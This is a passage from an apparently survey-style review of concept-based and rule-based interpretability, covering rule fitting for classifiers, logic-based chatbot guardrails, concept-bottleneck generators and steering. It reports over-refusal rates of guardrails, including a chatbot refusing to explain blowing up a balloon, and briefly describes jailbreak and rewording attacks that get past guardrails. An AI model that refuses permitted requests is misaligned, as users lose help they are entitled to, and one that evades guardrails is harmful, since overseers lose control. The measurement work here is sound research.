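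*From Semantics to Symbols*, a paper from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on learning from unreliable data, describes CogN-Syn, which uses a logic layer for text. A concept encoder first learns to map texts to a fixed vocabulary of concepts, and the logic layer then learns a small number of rules over them. Koh and colleagues described this sequential training, which prevents errors in predicting the label from changing what the concepts mean. The abstract describes the performance as competitive with black-box models but gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether logic layers work as well on text as on images.

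### Fitting rules to a finished classifier

All these methods except LENp require a designer to build the model around concepts. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a language model already fine-tuned as a classifier and searches for a short rule that reproduces its predictions.

J-Miner applies a "lens" to the classifier's hidden states, a calculation that converts each state into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. It collects the highest-scoring words across the text and several layers, leaving out those that name the task or its labels. Each word becomes a yes-or-no variable that is true if the word appears anywhere in the collection. J-Miner keeps the 16 variables whose frequency differs most between the predicted classes. It then fits either a logical rule with at most five literals or a weighted sum of all 16 variables.

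A variable can be true even if its word doesn't occur in the text. On average, only 9.8% of a text's true variables matched a word in it. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "bad" and "worse" are true, but so is "amazing", which the lens finds at "soooo". Both the logical rule and the weighted sum still label the text negative, as the classifier does.

In the table below, fidelity is the percentage of new texts on which a rule agrees with the classifier, and accuracy is the percentage on which it agrees with the correct label. The last column shows results for weighted sums of up to 16 words that literally occur in the text.

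| Task | Classifier accuracy | Logical rule, fidelity | Logical rule, accuracy | Weighted sum, fidelity | Weighted sum, accuracy | Literal words, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment | 90.5 | 81.8 | 80.7 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 62.3 |
| Formality | 94.8 | 94.0 | 91.2 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Movie reviews | 94.5 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 69.8 |
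| Toxicity | 85.5 | 89.5 | 84.3 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 61.0 |
| Sarcasm | 88.8 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 66.3 |

Gao and colleagues report a mean fidelity of 88.8% for weighted sums of 16 variables and 76.7% with just one variable. Always guessing the most common prediction would give about 54%. The logical rules average 86.0%, which is impressive for five literals. Simple rules work well for spam and formality but poorly for sarcasm, where the logical rule disagrees with the classifier on almost a third of the texts.

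High fidelity shows that a few variables can predict most of the classifier's answers on similar texts, but not that the classifier uses the rule. Gao and colleagues got nearly the same fidelity on four tasks with three ways of reading the hidden states: 89.9% with their lens, 90.8% with a simpler lens and 91.7% with sparse autoencoders. These methods produce different variables, and fidelity alone doesn't show which, if any, match the classifier's own calculation.

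A fitted rule is also least reliable when the classifier is wrong, which is when an auditor might need it most. In those cases, the weighted sums reproduced the classifier's answer only 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Checking the rule also can't verify the classifier. Even if the rule never returns "positive" when "bad" is true, the classifier might do so on texts where the two disagree.

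To test whether the words behind the variables affected the classifier's output, Gao and colleagues deleted those behind the most influential variable and ran the classifier again. On average, its score moved in the predicted direction 12.45 percentage points more often than after random deletions. In one toxic comment, the lens had detected "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words changed the classifier's label to non-toxic. But the deletion also switched off three other variables, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can't isolate the effect of one variable.

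### How much does the rule decide?

| Method | What picks the rule | Is it fixed before the text arrives? | Does it determine the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Concept Reasoner | A network writes one for each text | No | Yes, together with the truth degrees |
| Logic Explained Network | Conversion of the trained network | Yes | No, unless the formula replaces the network |
| LENp, global formula | A search over frequent local explanations | Yes | No, when it explains another classifier |
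| Concept-Based Memory Reasoner | A network selects from a learned set | The set is, but the choice isn't | Yes, once the network has selected it |
| LogicCBM | Training sets the gates and weights | Yes, if one operation dominates each gate | Yes, through a weighted sum |
| CogN-Syn | Training | Yes | Yes, by design |
| J-Miner | Fitting to a classifier's predictions | Yes | No, unless the rule replaces the classifier |

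Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier. They trained a much smaller text encoder to predict the 16 variables from the text, then computed the answer with the weighted sum they had already fitted, so the sum fully determined the answer. Its mean agreement with the original classifier rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When the encoder was also trained on the classifier's outputs, agreement reached 93.3%.

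However, the extra training made the variables less accurate. Their F1 score against the original variables fell from 0.686 to 0.655, and about four of the 16 were wrong for a typical text. On sarcasm, F1 fell from 0.466 to 0.363 while agreement with the classifier rose from 84.8% to 89.3%. The encoder had evidently learned to set some variables to whatever values made the sum match the classifier's prediction, even when the original values were different.

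## What changes when people write the rules?

Staff at the booking site can write the rule that bad food should prevent a good rating, so it doesn't have to be learned in training. The network then only has to determine whether the food is bad. This approach suits chatbot safety because the companies that run chatbots already have written policies about what the chatbots may say.

### Weighted rules about harm

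A guardrail is a program that checks the text going into or coming out of a language model. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) builds one from existing classifiers, which estimate the probability that a text belongs to each of several harm categories and the probability that it is unsafe overall. People write rules that connect these estimates. Direct rules link a category to the overall verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and indirect rules link one category to another, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm".

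Each rule has a weight, so it can be broken at a price. R²-Guard combines the rules with the estimates in a probabilistic graphical model, which considers every possible world, meaning every way of making the categories and the verdict true or false. The score of a world is

(product of the classifiers' probabilities for that world) × e^(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The final P(unsafe) is the total score of the worlds in which the text is unsafe, divided by the total score of all worlds. Suppose the classifiers give a text 0.6 for self-harm and 0.3 for unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. Since e² is about 7.39, the four worlds have these scores:

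| Self-harm | Unsafe | Classifiers' probability | Rule satisfied? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Yes | 1.33 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | No | 0.42 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Yes | 2.07 |

The rule applies only when self-harm is present, so the worlds without self-harm satisfy it. The two unsafe worlds add up to 2.22 out of 4.71, so P(unsafe) rises from 0.3 to 0.47.

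The same calculation lowers P(self-harm) from 0.6 to 0.37. The rule makes only one world relatively less likely, the one with self-harm and a safe verdict, so it lowers the probability of self-harm as well as the probability of safety. Even an infinite weight, which would eliminate that world, would raise P(unsafe) only to 0.30/0.58, or about 0.52. The calculation resolves the conflict partly by discounting the self-harm classifier's estimate, whereas a person who writes "self-harm implies unsafe" might expect P(unsafe) to end up at least as high as the initial P(self-harm).

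When all the rules lead directly to "unsafe", the sum has a simpler form. These rules can be broken only in a safe world, where each true category breaks one. A category with probability p and rule weight w therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 1/(1 − p + pe^(−w)), which is 2.08 in the example. In a second text, three categories at 0.4 each, with the same weight, would raise P(unsafe) from 0.3 to 0.60. Taking the highest category score instead would give 0.6 for the first text and 0.4 for the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, the highest score would flag only the first text, and the rules would flag only the second.

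Each category multiplies the odds by its own factor regardless of the other categories, much as each term contributes separately to a weighted sum. Only the indirect rules let one category change the effect of another.

### How much do the rules add?

Kang and Li tested R²-Guard on six datasets of safe and unsafe text using AUPRC, which measures how well a score separates the two and is 1 for a perfect classifier. R²-Guard averaged 0.869, compared with 0.772 for LlamaGuard, a language model fine-tuned as a guardrail. But R²-Guard uses the scores of LlamaGuard and two other classifiers, so some of its advantage may come from having more sources. An ensemble that took the highest score from the same three classifiers reached 0.816. The remaining gain of 0.053 comes from how R²-Guard combines the scores. The comparison doesn't include a learned weighted sum of the scores, so it doesn't show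 that the combination has to be logical.

When people write the rules, training still sets the weights. Kang and Li found that this training doesn't require labeled texts. They drew random sets of category scores, discarded the sets that contradicted the indirect rules, and labeled each remaining set unsafe if any score in it exceeded 0.5. Weights learned from these made-up scores worked about as well as weights learned from real data.

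The results on jailbreaks, prompts altered to get past a guardrail, look even better. Averaged over six attacks, R²-Guard flagged 98.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 74.7% for the ensemble. However, the test set contained only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and positive weights on direct rules can only raise P(unsafe). R²-Guard also did much worse against two other attacks that reword the whole prompt, flagging 58.1% and 37.5%, although Kang and Li note that rewording can make a prompt less harmful.

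The number of worlds doubles with each added category. To keep the calculation fast, R²-Guard can group related categories and reason about one group at a time, which took 6% of the time and left average AUPRC unchanged. A new category needs its own classifier and some new rules, but the existing classifiers don't change. In one test, Kang and Li added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence in turn, and R²-Guard adapted well to each.

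### Tracing a wrong verdict

A written policy is easier to audit when each concept has a plain definition and the rules are few enough to read. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote their policy in ProbLog, a programming language that calculates the probability of a rule's conclusion from the probabilities of its conditions. Under one rule, a reply is unsafe if the request seeks wrongdoing and the reply gives steps. For each condition, a language model reads the request and the draft reply, and PL-Guard compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word.

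PL-Guard acts on the strongest single rule if that rule's probability exceeds 0.5. This prevents many low probabilities from adding up to a violation, as the three categories at 0.4 did in R²-Guard. When a rule applies, the chatbot writes a new reply based on the result.

The test used 250 safe requests, some of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. A separate language model judged the final replies.

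| Method | Safe requests refused or limited | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard answered one unsafe request, compared with 12 for the judge, but it refused or limited 36 safe requests, compared with 13 for the judge. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A company could also make the judge stricter, but Chatterji and colleagues don't report how a stricter judge would compare with PL-Guard at the same refusal rate.

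When asked "How do I blow up a balloon?", the chatbot first refused to answer. PL-Guard assigned a probability of 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Their product, about 0.54, was just above the cut-off, so PL-Guard recommended a helpful answer. The margin is small because the probabilities are multiplied, as truth degrees are in product logic.

In another example, a user asked how to get someone else's official record. The language model gave "harmful request" 0.060 and "harmful reply" 0.107, so the rule for unsafe compliance came to 0.006 and PL-Guard let the answer through. The logic was sound, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute the failure to the estimates and to missing concepts for other people's records and for authorization. They suggest adding these concepts, which would not require retraining the language model. They also point out that the benchmark's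 label is debatable, because the reply only directed the user to the proper government office.

### Rules over a model's activations

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) applies rules written by people to concepts detected inside a language model as the model processes text. It detects these concepts using features from sparse autoencoders, which the section on finding concepts introduced. To find the features for a concept such as "bridge", the method compares words labeled with that concept to other words and selects the features whose average activation differs most between the two groups. In a new text, the concept counts as true if the activation of its features exceeds a threshold. A rule engine then applies the rules repeatedly until no new conclusions follow, and the system can shift the model's activations towards a conclusion.

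In the main example, the rule is "bridge and San Francisco and USA implies Golden Gate Bridge". A reader can see that this rule is wrong for the Bay Bridge, which is also in San Francisco.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two small models, with and without the method, and for GPT-4o without it. PrOntoQA tests chains of deduction about made-up creatures. ProverQA has similar problems in more natural language. In Rail2Country, the colors of a train's cars match a country's flag, and the harder version replaces "red" with phrases such as "like a tomato".

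| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama with rules | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma with rules | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colors named | 41.0 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, colors described | 29.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 92.8 | 39.4 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
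| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

The comparison is uneven because the rule engine received the premises already written as rules, while the other models had to read them as text. In one PrOntoQA problem, the rules lead from "Alex is a lempus" and "every lempus is a vumpus" through shumpus, impus and zumpus to "not fast". Any program that follows such rules can complete the chain, which explains why accuracy doesn't fall as the chain grows from one step to five. The scores therefore mainly measure whether the system recognizes the concepts in the question and gets the model to state the engine's answer.

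Helff and colleagues also gave the same rules to instruction-tuned versions of the two small models, which stayed near chance on PrOntoQA. So these models need something to carry out the deduction, even when they have the rules. On Rail2Country, a Llama model that wrote out its reasoning several times, with the final answer chosen by vote, beat the rule system, scoring 91.3% for named colors and 83.7% for described ones. But it used far more computation, generating about 11 million tokens compared with the rule system's 2,000.

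The written rules for Rail2Country are also incomplete. The rule for France is "blue and white and red", and the rule for the Netherlands is "red and white and blue". In ordinary logic these rules are identical, because "and" ignores order. Yet with Llama the system identified 100% of the French trains and 90% of the Dutch ones when the colors were named, so it must use the order of the cars in a way that the written rules don't show.

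In a test on harmful text, the rules simply classify text as "unsafe" if it falls into any of 14 categories, such as terrorism or animal abuse. Balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, rose from 57.9% with plain features to 83.0% when small decision trees combined several features into each concept. Rules this simple add little, so the gain must come almost entirely from better detection of the categories. Balanced accuracy for misinformation was only 62.0%, and Helff and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder had no features that matched it well.

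The method also requires some tuning of how strongly it shifts the activations. With Gemma on one-step PrOntoQA problems, accuracy was 94% at the best strength, but 76% at the next lower setting and 78% at the next higher one.

### Training a network to obey a rule

People can also use rules to change the network itself. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* (2024), Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first ask what an image classifier has learned. For a concept such as "striped", they collect 150 example images and 150 counterexamples, then train a linear classifier on the network's activations. They can then use its output as a truth degree in logical formulas. The formula "every striped, horse-like animal is a zebra" had a truth degree of 0.98 over 3,000 images.

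The network classified the quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown striped coat, as a zebra. To handle this exception, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added the rule that a striped, horse-like animal that isn't black and white is not a zebra. The rule's truth degree rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five rounds of further training. The network could also satisfy the rule by treating the quagga as black and white, so the high value alone doesn't show that it stopped classifying the quagga as a zebra. But the truth degree of "zebra" for the quagga image fell to 0.08, while that of "striped and horse-like" stayed high at 0.97.

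Similar work on fairness adds the constraint that men and women in the same risk class should receive the same predictions on average. On data about income, credit and repeat offending, the constraint improved measures of fairness without reducing accuracy.

After training, however, nothing enforces the rule. The network computes its answer without using any formula, so it can still violate the rule on individual images even with an average truth degree of 0.94. R²-Guard and PL-Guard apply their rules to every text, so people can change a rule and see its effect at once. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez leave applying their approach to large language models for future work.

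### Logic solvers check the inference, not the translation

Systems such as Logic-LM and LINC also combine a language model with logic, but for a different task. The language model translates the premises and the question into formulas, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. The model chooses the predicates for each problem, instead of estimating a fixed list of concepts that somebody defined in advance.

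*LINC* (2023) reports large gains in nearly every setting tested, and finds that its system makes different mistakes from models that reason in words. According to *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), solvers help with puzzles that require repeated backtracking, while reasoning in words is still better for short deductions and problems that rely on unstated assumptions.

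A solver can't check whether the formulas mean what the text means. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that translates the same verb as "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. The solver treats these as unrelated predicates, so it may miss an obvious conclusion. A faulty translation can also make a proof succeed. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists invented axioms and contradictory premises among the possible errors, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

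Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that a correct verdict doesn't show that the translation was right. Suppose the premises are "every student passed some exam" and "Ana is a student". If the model mistranslates the first premise as "everyone passed some exam", the solver still correctly concludes that Ana passed one. The error would matter only for a question about someone who isn't a student.

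Translation quality depends heavily on the model. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), a system that picks a solver for each problem reached 92.1% accuracy with GPT-4o but only 8.0% with small models without special training, mostly because their formulas were invalid. Invalid formulas are easy to detect, but a solver can also accept a formula that reverses a requirement or omits a qualifier. *SatIR* (2026), which matches patients to clinical trials, adds a separate check for these errors.

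### Exceptions, counts and the work of writing rules

Hand-written rules avoid translating each new text into formulas, but someone still has to turn the policy into rules once. Kang and Li acknowledge that people must specify the categories and how they relate. Chatterji and colleagues wrote four versions of their policy with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand. Going from four concepts to 16 reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 14.4% for refusals and from 2.0% to 0.5% for unsafe answers, but going to 24 changed neither rate. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025) write in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* that general-purpose tools for combining networks with rules are hard to learn, partly because some require developers to know a logic programming language.

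Some policies don't fit simple rules. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a customer-service policy under which a chatbot should pass a conversation to a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. Rephrased complaints count, but messages that add new information don't. A rule that joins a fixed list of concepts with "and" and "or" can't easily count repetitions in a conversation of arbitrary length, or apply a test only when an earlier result makes it relevant.

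SCOPE replaces the rules with a short program. Small language models answer narrow yes-or-no questions about parts of the text, and ordinary code counts and combines the answers. A stronger model writes the program and then looks for cases where it departs from the policy. On the customer-service task, a small model was 82% accurate with the program and 56% accurate with the whole policy as a prompt. Answers were also more stable in a different task, where two open-weight models using a SCOPE program changed their answers on 5–7% of inputs over five runs, while GPT-5.5 without the program changed its answers on 37%.

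The person now writes only the policy, in plain language. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on how the stronger model interprets that policy, because the same model labels the new cases used to correct the program. A company can read the finished code and trace each verdict to particular answers, but it would need its own test cases to check whether the model had misread the policy.

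## Can concepts and rules govern what a model writes?

A guardrail checks text that already exists. Controlling a model while it writes is harder because writing involves many more choices. A classifier assigns each review one label, usually from a handful, while a language model selects every token, often from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and each token has to fit the ones before it.

A few concepts can't carry all the information needed to predict the next word. Suppose the only values that reach the final step are "positive review" and "about a restaurant". These values are the same after "The waiter brought the" as after "We will certainly come", so the model would give every possible next word the same probability in both places. It could not make "soup" more likely after the first phrase and "back" more likely after the second. Designers therefore let other information pass alongside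 the concepts. As with the bypasses in classifiers, the model may then make its predictions without using the concepts.

### Concept neurons beside unnamed ones

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes an early generator with a concept layer, built for proteins. Sun and colleagues, whose classifier learned its concepts from similarity scores, built one for ordinary text. They started with Llama 3, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, and added two layers side by side at the end. One layer has a neuron for each concept, and the other has neurons that learn without concept labels. A final linear layer combines their outputs into a score for every token.

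Each concept neuron adds its value, times a weight for each token, to that token's score. Suppose the "sport" neuron has a weight of 0.05 for the token "match". Setting the neuron to 100 adds 5 to the score of "match", which multiplies the odds of "match" over a token with zero weight by e⁵, or about 148. The boost is the same at every position, so grammar has to come from the unnamed neurons.

The unnamed neurons could also learn to represent the topic, which would leave the "sport" neuron with little to do. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues use adversarial training. An extra linear classifier learns to recognize the concept from the unnamed neurons, while those neurons learn to make its predictions uniform, such as 25% for each of four topics. The whole model minimizes

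L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W)

where L_c is the error in the concepts and L_t the error in the next token. L_e is lowest when the extra classifier's predictions are uniform, L_d is that classifier's own error, and R(W) favors small and few weights between concepts and tokens. The extra classifier has no role after training.

The concepts tested were the class labels of four datasets. To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set the target neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then generated 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text belonged to the target class. The results are in percent.

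| Measure | Movie sentences | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success by chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Steering success, no adversarial training | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Steering success, adversarial training | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Concept accuracy, no adversarial training | 96.76 | 98.30 | 94.18 | 99.34 |
| Concept accuracy, adversarial training | 96.38 | 98.55 | 94.39 | 99.24 |

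Adversarial training raised steering success by 25 to 55 points but hardly changed concept accuracy. A neuron can therefore recognize a topic almost perfectly and still have little influence on what the model writes.

The text remained fairly fluent. Sun and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less accurately. On Yelp, perplexity was 13.03, compared with 6.62 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 without concepts. On DBpedia, it was slightly lower than for the model without concepts. They consider such differences unimportant because text that isn't fluent can reach a perplexity of about 500. However, they don't test how well the model without concepts does when prompted for a positive review, so the results don't show that concept neurons work better than a prompt.

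They also built a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two detect whether a request is benign or harmful, and two steer the reply towards benign or toxic text. Detection was 99.96% accurate, and steering succeeded 91.37% of the time. The user chooses which way to steer. No rule requires a benign reply to a harmful request, and the same controls can make the chatbot toxic.

### When the concept values are right and the text is wrong

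A concept is easy to set by hand when it is a single number, but when it is a vector, someone has to find the numbers that stand for a value such as "negative". Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied this problem with their own system, which writes restaurant reviews and controls sentiment, cuisine, tense and the gender label attached to the review in the dataset.

The encoder turns a review into 32 numbers for each property, and a small classifier recovers each property from its numbers. Another network, the injector, uses the numbers to adjust the generator's layers. During training, the numbers come from the review that the model is learning to reproduce. When the model writes a new review, there is no text to encode, so the numbers must come from another source.

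One obvious method is to invert the classifiers, adjusting the numbers they read until each classifier is confident that the text has the desired property. Suppose a classifier reads one number z and computes the probability of "negative" as 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), and that z lies between −2 and 2 for real reviews. At z = 2, the probability is already 0.98. Raising z to 5 increases it to 0.99995, so the adjustment continues past 2, outside the range the generator was trained on.

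The inverted numbers lay 3.3 to 3.7 times as far from the training data as a typical real review's numbers. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they changed the generator's hidden states about 40 times as much as a real review's numbers did. When Bing and Shao asked for a negative review of a bar, one model repeated words such as "class" and "kids".

Random guessing would get 42.5% of the properties right on average, because cuisine has five values and the other properties have two. Inversion scored between 41.5% and 46.9% with four generators on combinations of properties that had occurred in training. The failure appeared only in the text, not in the usual checks. Training went well, and the classifiers gave the inverted numbers a high probability of having the requested properties.

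Even an automatic check can fail to detect garbled text. In a simpler test with positive and negative Yelp reviews, the classifier that Sun and colleagues had used to measure steering gave inversion a score of 91.6%, because it tends to label garbled text as positive. A second classifier gave 50%, which is chance. The text's perplexity was 432, compared with 17 when the numbers came from a real review. Steering scores therefore need an accompanying measure of fluency. Sun and colleagues' own result holds up better, since Bing and Shao reran the released model and got the same 95%, and its text had low perplexity.

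To fix this, they use a small network to predict the average of each number over training reviews with the requested labels. Averaging removes the variation among reviews with the same labels, where each number had a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.33 between the averages for different label combinations. The table shows accuracy in percent when half of the possible combinations were missing from training.

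| Source of the numbers | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted classifiers | 48.47 | 50.75 | 52.82 |
| One real review | 49.46 | 67.79 | 62.04 |
| Predicted average | 55.91 | 69.53 | 60.48 |

Inversion does somewhat better than 42.5% here but trails the predicted average by 7 to 19 points. To test their explanation, Bing and Shao added a penalty for moving away from the training data. On familiar combinations, this raised the accuracy of inversion from 43.0% to 57.5% with GPT-2 and from 41.5% to 52.9% with Llama, so distance from the training data seems to be a major cause of the failure. The predicted average still did much better, at 67.7% with GPT-2 and 81.7% with Llama.

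The finding applies to generators that learn to respond to an encoder's numbers in this way. Even with the remedy, the system scored 61.50% on a combination missing from training, below the 68.69% scored by the best earlier method using the same medium-sized GPT-2 model.

### A generator with 33,000 named concepts

The generator of Sun and colleagues has at most 14 concepts in these tests. Bidusa and Markovitch object that it remains specific to its task and has concepts only at its last layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first objection with Steerling-8B, a general language model from the company Guide Labs. Steerling also has 8 billion parameters, but more than 33,000 named concepts, which it learned together with language from 1.35 trillion tokens. Another model labeled the training text with these concepts. Steerling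 writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order.

Its concept layer splits the last hidden state h at each position into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts' vectors, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so every token's score splits into the same three parts. If "goal" has a score of 5, for example, 3 might come from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

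The three parts always add up to the original hidden state, but only because ε is whatever the concepts leave over. So when Steerling writes without intervention, its token scores are the same as they would be if the hidden state skipped the concept layer. The layer breaks each prediction into contributions from the three parts, but it doesn't restrict what the model can predict.

Only training can push the model to use the concepts, by randomly dropping the remainder and sometimes replacing k with a version built from the concept labels. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the remainder entirely, but performance fell so much that they kept it. By their measure, the concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the token scores. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share a reader could understand may be much lower.

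On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, averaged 57.8%, with individual averages from 48.2% to 67.3%. Steerling's result is respectable because those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

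These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer itself lowers performance, because the models also differ in data, computation and design. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that it lowers performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. They report no such comparison at 8 billion parameters.

Steering Steerling means adding a concept's vector to the hidden states at several layers before the concept layer. In a test on 72 random concepts, a language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

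| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. For about a third of the concepts, the model's own concept value stayed near zero at every steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of steering during the original training, so they included four short phases of steering in the further training. The combined score then came close to prompting's, although they report the prompting result only for the earlier model.

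In a separate comparison, adding the steering phases to a short run of further training raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, so most of the improvement in the concept score seems to come from the rest of that training.

### Enforced rules and requested rules

None of these generators applies a logical rule to its concepts. If someone adds a rule, its effect depends on what enforces it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constraints in a training loss, which encourage a property, from constraints in the architecture, which guarantee it for every input. A rule in a prompt is just more text for the model to process, and the model can still write something that breaks it.

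Steerling provides a small example of an enforced rule. After instruction tuning, it sometimes filled whole blocks with the end-of-sequence token. Madsen and colleagues set that token's score to minus infinity, so its probability is zero whatever the rest of the network computes.

A rule about meaning is much harder to enforce than a rule about words. A model that cannot write "bad" or "awful" can still criticize a restaurant by writing that the soup arrived cold. Guardrails such as PL-Guard can check each finished draft for meaning, but the check is only as reliable as their estimates of the concepts.

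De Santis and colleagues tried the weaker option in 2024. They took the rule R-ICEM generated for a review, such as "good food and good service implies good restaurant", and put it in a language model's prompt, with instructions to judge the restaurant and explain the answer in line with the rule. They show two examples in which the model's output followed these instructions.

Two examples show that a model can comply, but not how often it does. A model that complied only half the time would succeed on both examples a quarter of the time, even if nobody had chosen them. The prompt also includes the conclusion "good restaurant", so the model can match the rule's conclusion without inferring it. When R-ICEM produces an odd rule, such as "good food and not good service" for a positive review, a model that complies will repeat it.

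### Seven rules for customer service

Wang (2026) tested rules on more cases in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*. A language model first scored customer-service dialogues on ten properties, such as how far the identity check had progressed. It also scored the recorded replies on ten others, such as how much they focused on verification. Wang trained a linear model on 60 examples to predict the reply's properties from the dialogue's, then approximated it with a small decision tree and turned the tree's seven branches into conditional rules. One such rule might be to concentrate on verification when the identity check is incomplete.

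All seven rules go into the prompt, and the language model decides which ones apply. Wang counted a reply as successful if it took the correct next step, followed company policy and made no unsupported factual claims. The table shows the number of successes in 30 dialogues for three versions of the instructions.

| Version | Basic prompt | Seven rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 25 | 18 |
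| Both warned against unsupported facts | 28 | 29 |
| Two properties at a time, short replies | 29 | 28 |

In the main result, the rules succeeded in 29 dialogues and the basic prompt in 28. Their outcomes differed in only three dialogues, with the rules alone succeeding in two and the basic prompt alone in one. If the two methods were equally good, the rules would win at least two of three such dialogues half the time. At this rate of disagreement, it would take roughly 700 dialogues to reliably detect a difference of one success in 30. Wang acknowledges that the result doesn't establish that the rules are better.

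The other versions give further reason for caution, because the rules did worse than the basic prompt in two of the three comparisons. Wang also revised the instructions while using the same 30 dialogues. The original rules sometimes encouraged the model to invent details, such as how long a refund would take. The same language model scored the properties, wrote the replies and judged them, so it could have missed its own mistakes.

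The rules also probably contain little useful information about how to reply. In a separate test, Wang used the linear model to pick out the real reply from 15 candidates. The score was the average of 1 divided by the real reply's rank, so always ranking it first would give 1. The linear model scored 0.284, slightly less than the 0.288 from using the same average reply profile for every dialogue. Other models scored higher, but the seven rules came from the linear model.

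The 29 successes show that a language model can write acceptable replies with these rules in its prompt, but not that it followed them. Wang counted good replies without checking whether they followed the rules, and the basic prompt, which had no rules, produced almost as many. A more direct test would reverse one rule at a time and check whether the replies changed in the dialogues where that rule applied.

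## Do the concepts and rules account for the prediction?

Wang's test did not show whether the rules had shaped the replies, and the same question arises for classifiers that give a rule with each label. If a model labels a restaurant good and gives "good food and good service" as the reason, this explains the label only if the two concept values mean what their names suggest and the rule determines the label. An explanation that meets both conditions may still be useless to its reader, and only a study of users can show whether it is.

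### Information hidden in a concept score

Take four reviews that never mention noise, so the correct value of "noisy" is 0 for each. A concept encoder might score them like this:

| Review | Rating | Correct value of "noisy" | Encoder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the cooking | Good | 0 | 0.08 |
| Praises the waiter | Good | 0 | 0.12 |
| Complains about cold soup | Bad | 0 | 0.31 |
| Complains about the bill | Bad | 0 | 0.35 |

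All four scores round to 0, so the encoder is 100% accurate on this concept. The correct values are all 0, so they can't help predict the ratings, but the scores predict them perfectly with any cut-off between 0.12 and 0.31. This could happen if complaints of all kinds share some wording with complaints about noise. A label predictor could learn to use the difference in scores, and it would then attribute both bad ratings to noise, which neither diner mentioned.

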